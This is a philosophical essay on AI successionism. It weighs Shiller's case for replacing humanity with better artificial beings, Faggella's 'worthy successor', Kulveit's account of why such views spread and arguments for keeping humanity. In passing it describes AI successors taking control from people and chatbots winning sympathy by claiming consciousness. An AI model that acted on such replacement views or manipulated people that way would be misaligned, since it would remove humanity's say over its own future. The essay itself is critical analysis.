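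6. So once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways to replace humanity. People could have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

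He assumes the first two steps. To support the second, he points out that evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, and that engineers needn't repeat its mistakes. But he is describing engineers who are free to build whatever they like. Companies build AI under competition, which is also a kind of selection, and they train it on human writing, which contains plenty of cruelty.

Shiller defends the third step, his Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it to a principle that more people accept. Suppose we get rich by burning fuel that ruins the climate two centuries from now. Our choice also affects who meets whom and who is born, so the people who suffer would never have existed otherwise. As long as their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think burning the fuel would be wrong. Shiller concludes that the wrong must be choosing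 a future with less well-being over one with more, and that we make the same choice if we decline to create a better future. He adds that if only harms counted, hardly any long-term policy would be permissible, because nearly all do some harm.

This shows that benefits to future people should count for something. But we could also explain why ruining the climate is wrong by saying that we owe whoever comes after us a decent life. Leaving them a ruined planet would violate that duty, but fulfilling it wouldn't require us to create the happiest beings possible. A future of humans with good lives would be enough.

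The fourth step depends on hardware that doesn't exist. Shiller is right that people need farmland and houses, but a human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a single chip in a modern AI data centre. The step also applies to other animals, and Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free still more resources.

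Shiller discusses three objections. The first is that we may need our flaws, because a life without struggle would be shallow. He replies that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that engineers could give artificial creatures whichever obstacles do them good. The second is that we might prefer to perfect humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could always keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

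Shiller makes this concession in passing, but it raises the question of how many humans to keep. If keeping a few requires little sacrifice, keeping everyone who wants to stay may require little too.

### Ten billion humans and a trillion successors

Shiller doesn't give any numbers, but a simple example shows what his argument depends on. Take 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 1. Engineers could instead create a trillion successors, each with a welfare of 2 if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't. Suppose the chance that they are conscious is only 10 per cent. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, the expected total for the successors is

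$$0.1\times 2\times 1{,}000\text{ billion}=200\text{ billion},$$

which is twenty times the human total of 10 billion. Replacement would have the higher expected total even if the chance of consciousness were 1 per cent. The total view would then have us accept a 99 per cent chance of a world in which nobody feels anything, which is a reason to doubt that we should rank such gambles by their expected totals.

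So far we have assumed that we must choose between humans and successors, but the two could share resources. If humans used 1 per cent of them, there would be enough left for 990 billion successors.

| | Total if the successors are conscious (10% chance) | Total if they aren't (90% chance) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Successors alone | 2,000 billion | 0 | 200 billion |
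| Both, with humans using 1% of resources | 1,990 billion | 10 billion | 208 billion |

Keeping the humans gives the higher expected total. If they use a share $s$ of the resources, both together beat the successors alone when

$$10+200(1-s)>200,$$

or when $s$ is less than 5 per cent. Replacement wins only if humans use more than that.

The threshold depends on how sure we are that the successors are conscious. If the chance were 50 per cent, humans could use only 1 per cent of the resources before replacement gave the higher total. If the successors were certain to be conscious, humans could use only half a per cent. So on the total view, the case for coexistence weakens as we become more confident that the successors are conscious.

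The example also fixes the human population at 10 billion. If 10 billion humans can live on 1 per cent of the resources, and humans could multiply until they used all of them, there would be a trillion humans with a total welfare of 1,000 billion, five times the expected total for the successors. The total view favours whichever population, human or machine, gets more welfare out of the resources.

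### What a person-affecting view concludes

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If we never create the trillion successors, that is not worse for any of them, because they will never exist. On this view, the 200 billion units of expected welfare therefore give us no reason to replace anyone.

On a person-affecting view, whether replacement is bad depends on how it happens. If the successors kill people or take away what they live on, replacement is worse for those people and nothing offsets the harm. But if everyone now alive has a long and happy life and freely decides not to have human children, replacement is worse for nobody. The view neither requires nor condemns such an ending, so it protects living people much better than it protects the species.

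Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views about extinction into three kinds. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad. On further-loss views, the loss of everything that would have come afterwards is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity ended. Person-affecting views are usually equivalence views. Shiller's view is pro-extinctionist, though he wants humanity to end only if something better takes its place.

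A strict person-affecting view also faces a problem in Shiller's climate example. The people who suffer from the ruined climate would not have existed had we chosen differently, so our choice isn't worse for them. Anyone who thinks we would still be wronging the future needs a further principle, and that principle may also give weight to the successors' welfare.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella asks researchers and policy experts on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, what should come after humanity. He wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He says it must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value.

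Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that he explains his reasons by comparing consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and experience forms of bliss that we can't imagine, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

Comparing consciousness to a torch that humans pass to their successors supports spreading consciousness, but not replacing humans. One torch can light another without going out, and people could likewise spread consciousness and continue to exist.

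An unconscious machine that killed everyone in pursuit of a pointless goal would fail Faggella's first condition, so a person could share his standard and still oppose any AI project that couldn't show its product was conscious. The second condition excludes less, because the new experiences it requires needn't be good. A civilisation that kept inventing new kinds of torture would satisfy it. It is also unclear whose glad consent would count, since people disagree about what they would gladly hand over and to whom.

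### Would the successors feel anything?

Faggella's first condition is hard to check. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner propose asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as something more than its body, and how it understands ideas such as reincarnation or swapping bodies with someone else. They expect a being with no inner life to find these ideas hard to grasp. But language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about them. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think advanced models could easily pass such a test unless developers restricted what they learned.

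Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors as a fallback in case something like irreversible climate change or an incurable virus makes extinction hard to avoid. They believe humanity has absolute intrinsic value and don't want to replace it. Each successor would be a humanoid robot that imitated a particular person. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's behaviour so that it can take the girl's place if she dies. The robots would receive people's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells, and an algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on.

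These robots probably wouldn't be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of the world's value. The robots could treat each other well. If life had died out, they might also restart it from chemicals and speed up evolution towards beings like us.

Alexandre Erler replied the same year in a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. He worries that the proposal means accepting extinction too quickly, and that the effort might be better spent on preventing it. He also doubts that the proposal would help if the threat were a rogue AI. Successors strong enough to protect themselves from such an AI would amount to a friendly AI, which could protect humans too.

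Erler's main doubt is whether successors without consciousness would achieve anything of value. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything we did, even if we finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The same doubt applies to a world full of programs like DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero that kept making great advances in science and the arts, with no one aware of them. He thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

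In their answer, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that robot successors are still worth creating, though not in order to hasten our extinction. Erler seems right that the robots' own lives would have little value if they felt nothing. They could still be useful, as a seed bank is, because they might bring back something that does have value. That would make them a safeguard in case we go extinct, which is no reason to bring extinction about.

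Shiller calls doubts about artificial consciousness "very reasonable", but he points out that relying on them doesn't answer the moral question. If scientists learned how to build conscious machines and how to recognise them, the objection would disappear. In the example with a trillion successors, the doubt was already very large, and replacement still came out better than having only humans. The doubt is a reason to keep humans alongside their successors.

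### Aims worth having

Conscious successors could still fill the universe with something worthless. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He compared this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't reach someone who is nine-tenths like your friend. His main example is boredom. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

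If the experience were pleasant enough, the total view would rank that future very highly. So anyone who finds the endless replay horrifying has a reason to reject the total view, and therefore the calculation that made replacement look attractive.

However, Yudkowsky's argument may prove too much. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, an essay in his 2024 series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people's values differ too. If a small difference in values becomes enormous once someone has the power to remake the universe, then you should also fear a future designed by a stranger, or perhaps by your brother. Either values are less fragile than Yudkowsky thought, or we should worry about any human or machine having that much power.

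In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith writes that people with different values have managed to live together through tolerance, respect for boundaries and a willingness to share. He thinks we could treat artificial minds the same way, even if we didn't like their goals. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI whose goal is to turn everything into paper clips.) This is another argument for coexistence, because a world with many independent groups doesn't depend on any one of them having the right values.

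Carlsmith doesn't think kindness will make artificial minds safe. In another essay, he recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed and ate him.

### Nobody has asked everyone else

Most people haven't agreed to be replaced, and most would probably refuse. *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, thought Page and Sutton were "playing dice" with humanity. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery.

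Shiller's proposal avoids this objection, since it relies on people's own choices. But it probably wouldn't lead to extinction, because practically everyone would have to keep agreeing to it for centuries. If the population halved each generation, 10 billion people would take 34 generations, or about a thousand years, to die out. If a group making up even 1% of the population kept having enough children to replace itself, there would still be 100 million people at the end.

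Voluntary decline would also bring nearly all the benefits Shiller describes long before humans died out. After five generations, about 310 million humans would remain, using about 3 per cent of the resources humanity uses now and leaving the other 97 per cent for the artificial population. The remaining 29 generations of decline would free only the last 3 per cent, so there would be little reason to insist on them.

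A successionist could answer that no great change has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody voted on the industrial revolution, for example, but people who disliked its effects could still form unions and pass factory laws. People who lost out to a successor that controlled everything might have no way to object afterwards, so there is more reason to ask them first.

### A good successor is no reason for haste

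Even if some possible successor would be worth handing the future to, it wouldn't follow that we should build one soon, or that the first one we could build would be any good. Kulveit accuses successionists of moving from the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the much stronger claim that whatever succession we get will be good. He thinks a wiser humanity might eventually choose to hand over the future, and that we are still very far from the limits of our own wisdom.

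On the total view, delaying replacement to do more research can add a great deal of expected value. Suppose the successors' civilisation would last a million years, and a century of research would raise the chance of their being conscious from 10 to 11 per cent. The delay would lose 0.01 per cent of the expected total value, but the research would raise that total by 10 per cent.

The answer changes if humanity might die out in the meantime and leave no successors at all. With a 0.1 per cent risk of this each year, the chance of getting through the century is

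$$0.999^{100}\approx 0.905.$$

Waiting would then multiply the expected total by about $0.905\times1.1$, or 0.995, a slight net loss. This is the best argument for hurrying, but it applies only to dangers unrelated to AI, because building AI in a hurry increases the danger from AI itself.

None of this shows that replacement would always be wrong. A reader of *Alignment and Succession* commented that it isn't legitimate to rule out every possible form of succession now, but that we should think very carefully before making irreversible changes. If we wait, we can still choose succession later or decide against it.

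### Who holds these views?

Successionism has some prominent supporters, but nobody knows how many people hold the view. David A. Price, in his October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, called it a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers regularly express such views over dinner and at parties. Some believe that people who favour humans over AI have a "mind virus". Lanier said that few people hold the belief, but that "they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

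In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US government AI policy. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies said he would be "okay" with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

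This is good evidence that such people exist and that some of them work at the leading companies. It is weak evidence of how common they are, because Faggella chose the guests and would naturally invite people who were interested in the subject. The guests also disagreed. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going, and one biologist hoped that people would merge with AI.

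*Vox* calls the view "highly influential", citing the spread of effective accelerationism as part of the evidence. But Marc Andreessen admires that movement and still says that people will always be the masters of technology. The surveys of AI researchers asked how likely human extinction was, but didn't ask whether it would be acceptable. People in online discussions sometimes say that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers would accept being replaced, but no survey seems to support this figure.

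### Why such beliefs might spread

Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests that successionism might attract people who build AI because they have conflicting thoughts that make them uncomfortable. Many of them want to think of themselves as good people, but they build AI despite knowing the arguments that it could be disastrous. They may also be used to believing that technical progress makes life better, but sad at the thought that machines will make their own talents obsolete.

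An idea that removes the discomfort will spread more easily, whether or not it is true. Successionism does this very well, because AI developers who accept it can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good. It draws on attitudes that are already common, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, the comparison of AI to children and the belief that progress is inevitable. Kulveit thinks AI systems may also help spread the idea, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win people's sympathy.

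Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he says his account is about why such ideas spread, not whether they are true. The account therefore can't refute them. A student may believe that the Earth is round only because she wants to please her teacher, but her belief is still true. One reader objected that Kulveit could have written nearly the same essay about people who fear AI, who also get to see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about those beliefs and had made notes for an essay on them.

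Kulveit's explanation does give us a reason to discount agreement among AI researchers. If many of them came to accept replacement, it might not be because they had seen something the rest of us had missed, since they would have a motive to accept it even if the arguments were bad. That motive doesn't affect Shiller's premises or the arithmetic.

Kulveit's account can also be tested. He expects the pressure to be greatest on people who work closest to advanced AI, and to grow as it approaches. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside the leading laboratories than among computer scientists elsewhere, and should become more common each year. Nobody has yet published a survey that tests this.

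## What reasons are there to keep humanity going?

Even if the arguments for replacing humanity are flawed, that alone is not a reason to keep humanity going. Preventing extinction also doesn't save anyone from death in the long run. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, though other people will outlive them.

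One common reason for keeping humanity going is that a longer future could contain more happy lives. Posthuman successors could have happy lives too, so this reason doesn't favour humans in particular. Other philosophers appeal to loyalty, our dependence on the people who come after us, the value of humanity itself, or the value of keeping what we already have.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006, the English philosopher Bernard Williams defends caring specially about human beings just because they are human. He begins by denying that anything matters to the universe, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. Bertrand Russell, by contrast, wrote gloomily about how tiny we are in space, as if there were a cosmic scale of importance on which we scored badly. Humans are important to us, and Williams thinks that is all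 we need to claim.

Critics such as Peter Singer object that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because he's white". Williams thinks the two work differently. Racists who had to defend themselves rarely cited race alone. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, a falsehood they believed because it suited them. "It's a human being" doesn't depend on such claims. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are.

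I don't think this difference is enough to clear us of prejudice. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that a racist could also use race as a bare reason, and would be no better than one who made excuses. Grau, who defends Williams, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked. Williams himself admits that the difference doesn't prove ours isn't a prejudice. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise the question of which group loyalties are acceptable and why this one should need no justification.

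Williams's better argument is about who can object. Black people and women could speak for themselves and demand reasons from those who oppressed them. Other animals can't, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. But this argument doesn't apply to artificial successors that can talk. Williams says that if intelligent aliens arrived, anyone who thought the only question was how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". Towards such beings, loyalty to humanity would resemble loyalty to a country, which can be a good reason to want your country to continue but doesn't justify enslaving its neighbours.

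### Wiser and kinder aliens

Williams imagines several kinds of alien. Hostile ones pose no moral difficulty, because we would defend ourselves. Others have faces crawling with what look like worms, but they are kind and want to live closely with us. The more troubling visitors are good-looking, reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they would painlessly rid us of that attachment. Some people would resist, and others would collaborate on principle.

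Suppose the aliens then conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators who have given up all special concern for humans can't easily object, because their reluctance might be one more prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Grau quotes Singer's reply: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would find it necessary to remove us, but he would accept the verdict if one did. Savulescu says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line", though he allows people to resist out of self-interest. Self-interest protects only people who already exist, so it would not save the species from aliens who let everyone live comfortably but stopped them from having children.

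Singer's answer is consistent, and Williams doesn't refute it. He does show that loyalty to humanity is a coherent ethical idea that most of us already use, so people who feel it don't have to prove that humans are better than their replacements. No successor could satisfy this loyalty just by being good. But Williams gives people who don't feel this loyalty little reason to adopt it.

Williams also attacks the impartial standpoint itself. Some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes in all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thinks that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that such an observer would take in happiness as well. Grau answers that happiness would be little consolation to a sane person who felt all that pain. I think Singer is right here, because an impartial judge doesn't have to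 feel everything she counts, just as a hospital manager can allocate beds fairly without sharing each patient's pain.

It is also unclear who counts as one of us. Savulescu imagines that half the world's people turn out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes from this that species can't matter. Grau replies that "human being" is an everyday idea, older than genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would still count as human beings. That seems right, but then successors that grew up in human families might count too.

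### Kinship

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery bases her loyalty to humanity on kinship. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, she writes that she wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She is content that apes evolved into humans, because each generation came from the last. But if chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet, she would call that replacement, however good the llamas were.

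She says that biology has hardwired this preference in her. A reader answered that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. Preferring your own family is easier to defend than vengefulness, since you can do it and still treat strangers fairly. But genetic kinship fades quickly. A descendant ten generations away inherits on average only

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}$$

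of your genome from you, so genes can hardly explain why you should care about people in the year 3000. Affection may explain it better, but parents also love adopted children. Panickssery's argument is therefore stronger against successors that push humans aside than against successors that people have brought up as their own.

### If nobody came after us

In his 2012 Tanner Lectures, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who doesn't believe that anyone lives on after death, used "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own has ended. To find out how much this afterlife matters to us, he imagined losing it. In his doomsday scenario, you live out your natural life, but thirty days after your death an asteroid destroys the Earth. In his infertility scenario, which he took from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but nobody can have children.

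Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture", as MIT OpenCourseWare summarises it, is that people would stop valuing many of their activities and lose their emotional attachment to them if they expected humanity to die out soon. A cancer researcher, for example, has no reason to start work that will take forty years to reach patients if there won't be any patients. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* gives political activism, building institutions and protecting the environment as further examples. Scheffler thinks people might also stop valuing art, history and philosophy, and perhaps even food, drink and sex. NYU Law (2012) quotes him as saying that without humanity's future as a frame of reference, our sense of importance "begins to erode".

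He notes that practically everyone now alive will be dead within 120 years, and that people manage to live with that. If the infertility scenario would devastate us, he concludes, then the birth of strangers we will never meet matters more to us, in at least one respect, than our own survival or that of our friends.

Scheffler's conjecture is a prediction about how people would feel, and nobody has tested it on a population that expected to be the last. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that both scenarios might leave value and meaning firmly in place. A nurse would still have patients, and they would need her more as the population aged. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* suggests that people might become detached even from simple pleasures that have nothing to do with the future. That is less plausible, since people with only weeks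 to live can still enjoy a good meal. The conjecture seems right about long projects but doubtful about much of daily life. Even people who found enough else to do could reasonably grieve that nobody would follow them.

Artificial successors could replace some of what we would lose. If the machines cared about proofs and enjoyed music, mathematicians would still have readers and composers would still have listeners. But machines that can't get cancer wouldn't need cancer research. Scheffler's argument therefore gives us a reason to want successors who will carry on the things we care about. So far, human children who grow up with those things are the safest choice of successor.

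### Humanity's own value

Loyalty and dependence both start from what people happen to care about. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, asks instead whether humanity deserves to continue because of what it is. He compares two answers. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is an appropriate response to that value.

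The two answers can lead to different choices. Suppose one future has ten billion people for a thousand years and another has one billion people for ten thousand years. Both contain ten trillion years of human life. If all the years are equally good, someone who counts happy years has no reason to prefer either future, but someone who values humanity for its own sake can prefer the second because humanity lasts ten times as long.

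Frick compares humanity to natural wonders and great works of art. Someone who loves blue whales would be dismayed if they died out, but doesn't want as many of them as the sea can hold. In the same way, valuing humanity requires only enough people in each generation to keep humanity going, so it doesn't oblige a couple to have a child just because the child would be happy.

Whether successors could take humanity's place depends on what makes humanity valuable. If its value lies in reasoning, art and moral concern, conscious machines with those abilities could have the same kind of value. Humanity would still be worth keeping, just as a great cathedral is worth keeping after a second one is built. If its value lies in a particular history that began in Africa some 300,000 years ago, a successor could add to that history but couldn't have an equivalent one of its own.

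*'Humanity'* notes that Frick leaves open what counts as humanity surviving. It suggests that people tend to think of humanity as something like a corporate entity, independent of the individuals who make it up. An orchestra can replace all its players over fifty years and remain the same orchestra. If humanity is like that, it might be able to admit artificial members one at a time and survive after the last biological member is gone.

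### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep that very thing, even when we could replace it with something slightly better. This didn't commit him to right-wing politics, because he thought injustice had no value and so wasn't worth conserving.

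Suppose a painter offers to cover a museum's good fresco with a slightly better one. A curator who cared only about the amount of beauty on the wall would accept. Cohen would say that she valued the fresco only for its beauty and not for itself. The welfare case for replacing humanity similarly treats humanity as a means of turning resources into well-being.

Cohen's bias towards existing things can be outweighed. Suppose we add 20 points to the value of anything that already exists. We would then keep a fresco worth 100 rather than replace it with one worth 110, but we would replace it with one worth 150. A modest bias of this kind would protect humanity from replacement by slightly better successors, but most defenders of replacement expect successors to be enormously better.

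Cohen also described a more personal kind of attachment. He had used the same eraser since he became a lecturer and wouldn't have exchanged it for a new one. This kind of attachment can be much stronger. Few parents would exchange their son for a child ten times as talented, and people who feel this way about humanity won't be persuaded by how good its successors would be.

Cohen's reasoning would have supported preserving *Homo erectus* rather than letting us replace it. That doesn't refute Cohen, because our ancestors could have had good reason to want their own kind to last, even though we are glad of what came later. But once valuable artificial minds existed, his conservatism would also give us a reason to preserve them.

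### Does it matter when the end comes?

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman asks why it should be worse for humanity to die out sooner rather than later. It will die out eventually, since the universe can't support life forever, so we can affect only the date. A later date would allow more people to live, but many of us don't think that having more people is better in itself. If it is no better for twenty billion people to live at once than ten billion, it is hard to see why it should be better for the extra ten billion to live later. Lenman also denies that human history has a natural shape, like that of a play, which an early end would spoil.

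He accepts that people have reasons to keep humanity going that depend on when they live. We love our children, we want others to continue our work, and the last generation would probably have a hard time. These are good reasons to prevent extinction in the next century. They give us hardly any reason to prefer extinction in a million years to extinction in 900,000, but few people seem troubled by that difference.

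Frick could reply that valuing a thing normally includes wanting it to last, even if it can't last forever. A conservator repairing a Vermeer knows the paint will eventually decay, but she still has a reason to preserve the painting this year, and someone will have the same reason next year. Lenman could accept this, because each conservator's reason depends on when she lives. The disagreement between Frick and Lenman then makes little practical difference, since every generation would have a reason to keep humanity going for a while longer.

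Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to ask whom extinction would wrong. On this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. They may object only on behalf of individuals, and someone who never exists has no complaint. The end of civilisation, or of the only intelligent life we know of, gives nobody a complaint unless it harms them. She concludes that extinction wrongs people only if it causes pain, early death or distress to those who are alive.

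An event can be bad without wronging anyone, so Finneron-Burns and Frick could both be right. If lightning burns down an ancient library, we lose something valuable even though nobody has done wrong. Finneron-Burns's argument also makes Scheffler's conjecture more important. If the last generations would lose much of what they live for, they would have a serious complaint against anyone who caused the extinction, even if it was physically painless.

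### A quiet ending

Suppose people gradually choose to have fewer children until, in 2500, the last human dies in bed at ninety. Nobody was forced or tricked into this, and machines cared well for the old. In one version, only plants and animals remain. In the other, conscious and kindly machines continue human science and music. The table shows what each view seems to imply.

| View | Only plants and animals remain | Good artificial successors remain |
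|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (Williams) | A loss to mourn, though there was no enemy to resist | Still a loss, unless the successors count as "us" |
| Kinship (Panickssery) | A loss | Still a loss, unless they descend from people step by step |
| Dependence (Scheffler) | Bad for the last generations | Less bad, if the machines carry on what people cared about |
| Final value (Frick) | Bad | Bad, unless humanity can have artificial members |
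| Conservatism (Cohen) | Bad | Bad, unless the successors are far better |
| Lenman | Seen from outside time, no worse than a later ending | The same |
| Finneron-Burns | Wrongs nobody, if the last generations don't suffer | The same |

Loyalty is hard to apply here, because Williams asks which side we are on and this story has no opposing side. A dying language may be a better comparison. When parents each choose to raise their children in a more useful language, the old one can disappear without anyone acting wrongly, and its last speakers may still mourn it.

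Preventing the quiet ending would also mean getting people to have children they didn't want. None of these reasons seems strong enough to justify forcing them, but they do justify government efforts to make parenthood easier, such as paying for childcare.

### What people say about extinction

Philosophers often test such views against their own reactions, which may not be typical. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied the reactions of 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and a group of British students. In the first study, most of the 183 American participants thought that humanity should try to prevent its extinction.

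The main experiment adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank these the same way, so the researchers asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who thinks the second difference is greater finds extinction "uniquely bad", because it removes the whole future as well as the remaining fifth of the population. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater.

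In the largest sample, 1,251 British adults each received one of five versions at random.

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | 23% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% |
| Catastrophe sterilises humans and kills nobody | 47% |
| Catastrophe kills humans; participants have to consider long-term consequences | 50% |
| Catastrophe kills humans; any survivors would go on to a very good future | 77% |

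When billions of people die in the story, most participants apparently think more about those deaths than about the lost future. The share who find extinction uniquely bad doubles when the story has no deaths. The result for zebras suggests that people find it easier to value a species for its own sake when it isn't their own and they aren't imagining its members as neighbours.

The sterilisation version is closest to the quiet ending, although in that version people have no choice. Slightly more than half of the participants still thought that the step from no sterilisation to 80 per cent was worse than the step from 80 to 100. Philosophers therefore can't assume that everyone shares Parfit's judgement. These participants would not necessarily be happy for humanity to end, since a person can think both steps terrible.

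The experiment doesn't show whether people would value a very good future as much if it belonged to successors, because it belonged to humans in every case. Another version could give that future to machines after the last human had died. If the share stayed near 77 per cent, it would mean that people care about the good future mainly because humans are in it. If it fell sharply, it would mean that many would be content for machines to have it. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Vox guesses that the average person would find Faggella's answers repugnant, which is plausible, but disgust at a proposal isn't evidence of which of these reasons people have.

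### Humanism in 2026

In 2026, Pope Leo XIV defended humanity on religious grounds in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. Vox quotes his warning that new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity and that we have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". In Catholic teaching, God made humans in his own image and became one of them. If that is true, humans have the absolute importance that Williams denied, and no machine could acquire it by being cleverer or kinder. This would be a firmer basis for defending humanity than any secular argument, but it gives no reason to people who don't share the faith. The duty to remain human also seems to concern how people live more than how long the species lasts, since Christians traditionally expect God to end history.

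According to Vox, this kind of humanism accepts technology that cures disease but rejects technology that augments the species. The two are hard to separate. A measles vaccine prevents disease, but it does so by giving a healthy child protection she wouldn't otherwise have, which is a kind of augmentation. Vox also objects that people have always changed, since even the shift to farming reshaped our jaws.

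Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told Vox that the older view is "the naive version of humanism". In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she takes up the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea of autofabrication. Ortega held that humans have no ready-made nature that determines what they will become, so they have to keep making themselves.

If Vallor is right, we can't justify keeping humanity going by listing fixed traits that only humans have. We could instead value people's continuing ability to decide what to become. Descendants with altered bodies could keep that ability, so her humanism is compatible with much transformation. Replacing human beings would end their ability to decide, and if a company built the successor, a few people would have made the final decision about humanity's future for everyone else.

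A successionist could reply that machines might take over self-making, as Faggella hopes. Vallor compares present AI systems to mirrors because they reflect what people have already written and done, and a mirror can't decide what to become. Her comparison fits systems trained on existing human writing, but it doesn't rule out a later machine with experiences and aims of its own.

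## Which human-centred goals still make sense if humanity may not last?

Most human-centred goals still make sense if humanity probably won't last. Some would have less time to produce benefits, some would need successors to carry them on, and a few would become more urgent. People who think such goals are pointless usually start from a forecast that humans will lose control and conclude that we should stop resisting the loss.

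Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a similar thought from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a company that aims to automate all work. They write that our only choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave it to somebody else. But if people can hasten the revolution, its date isn't fixed. If the revolution will leave people powerless, delaying it by ten years gives eight billion people ten more years of having a say.

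### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers called a version of this inference the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a work of 44 BC, applies it to a sick man:

1. If it is fate that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fate that you won't recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fate.
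4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument works just as well if we replace "it is fate" with "it has always been true". This makes it similar to the modern version, which relies on a forecast instead of fate.

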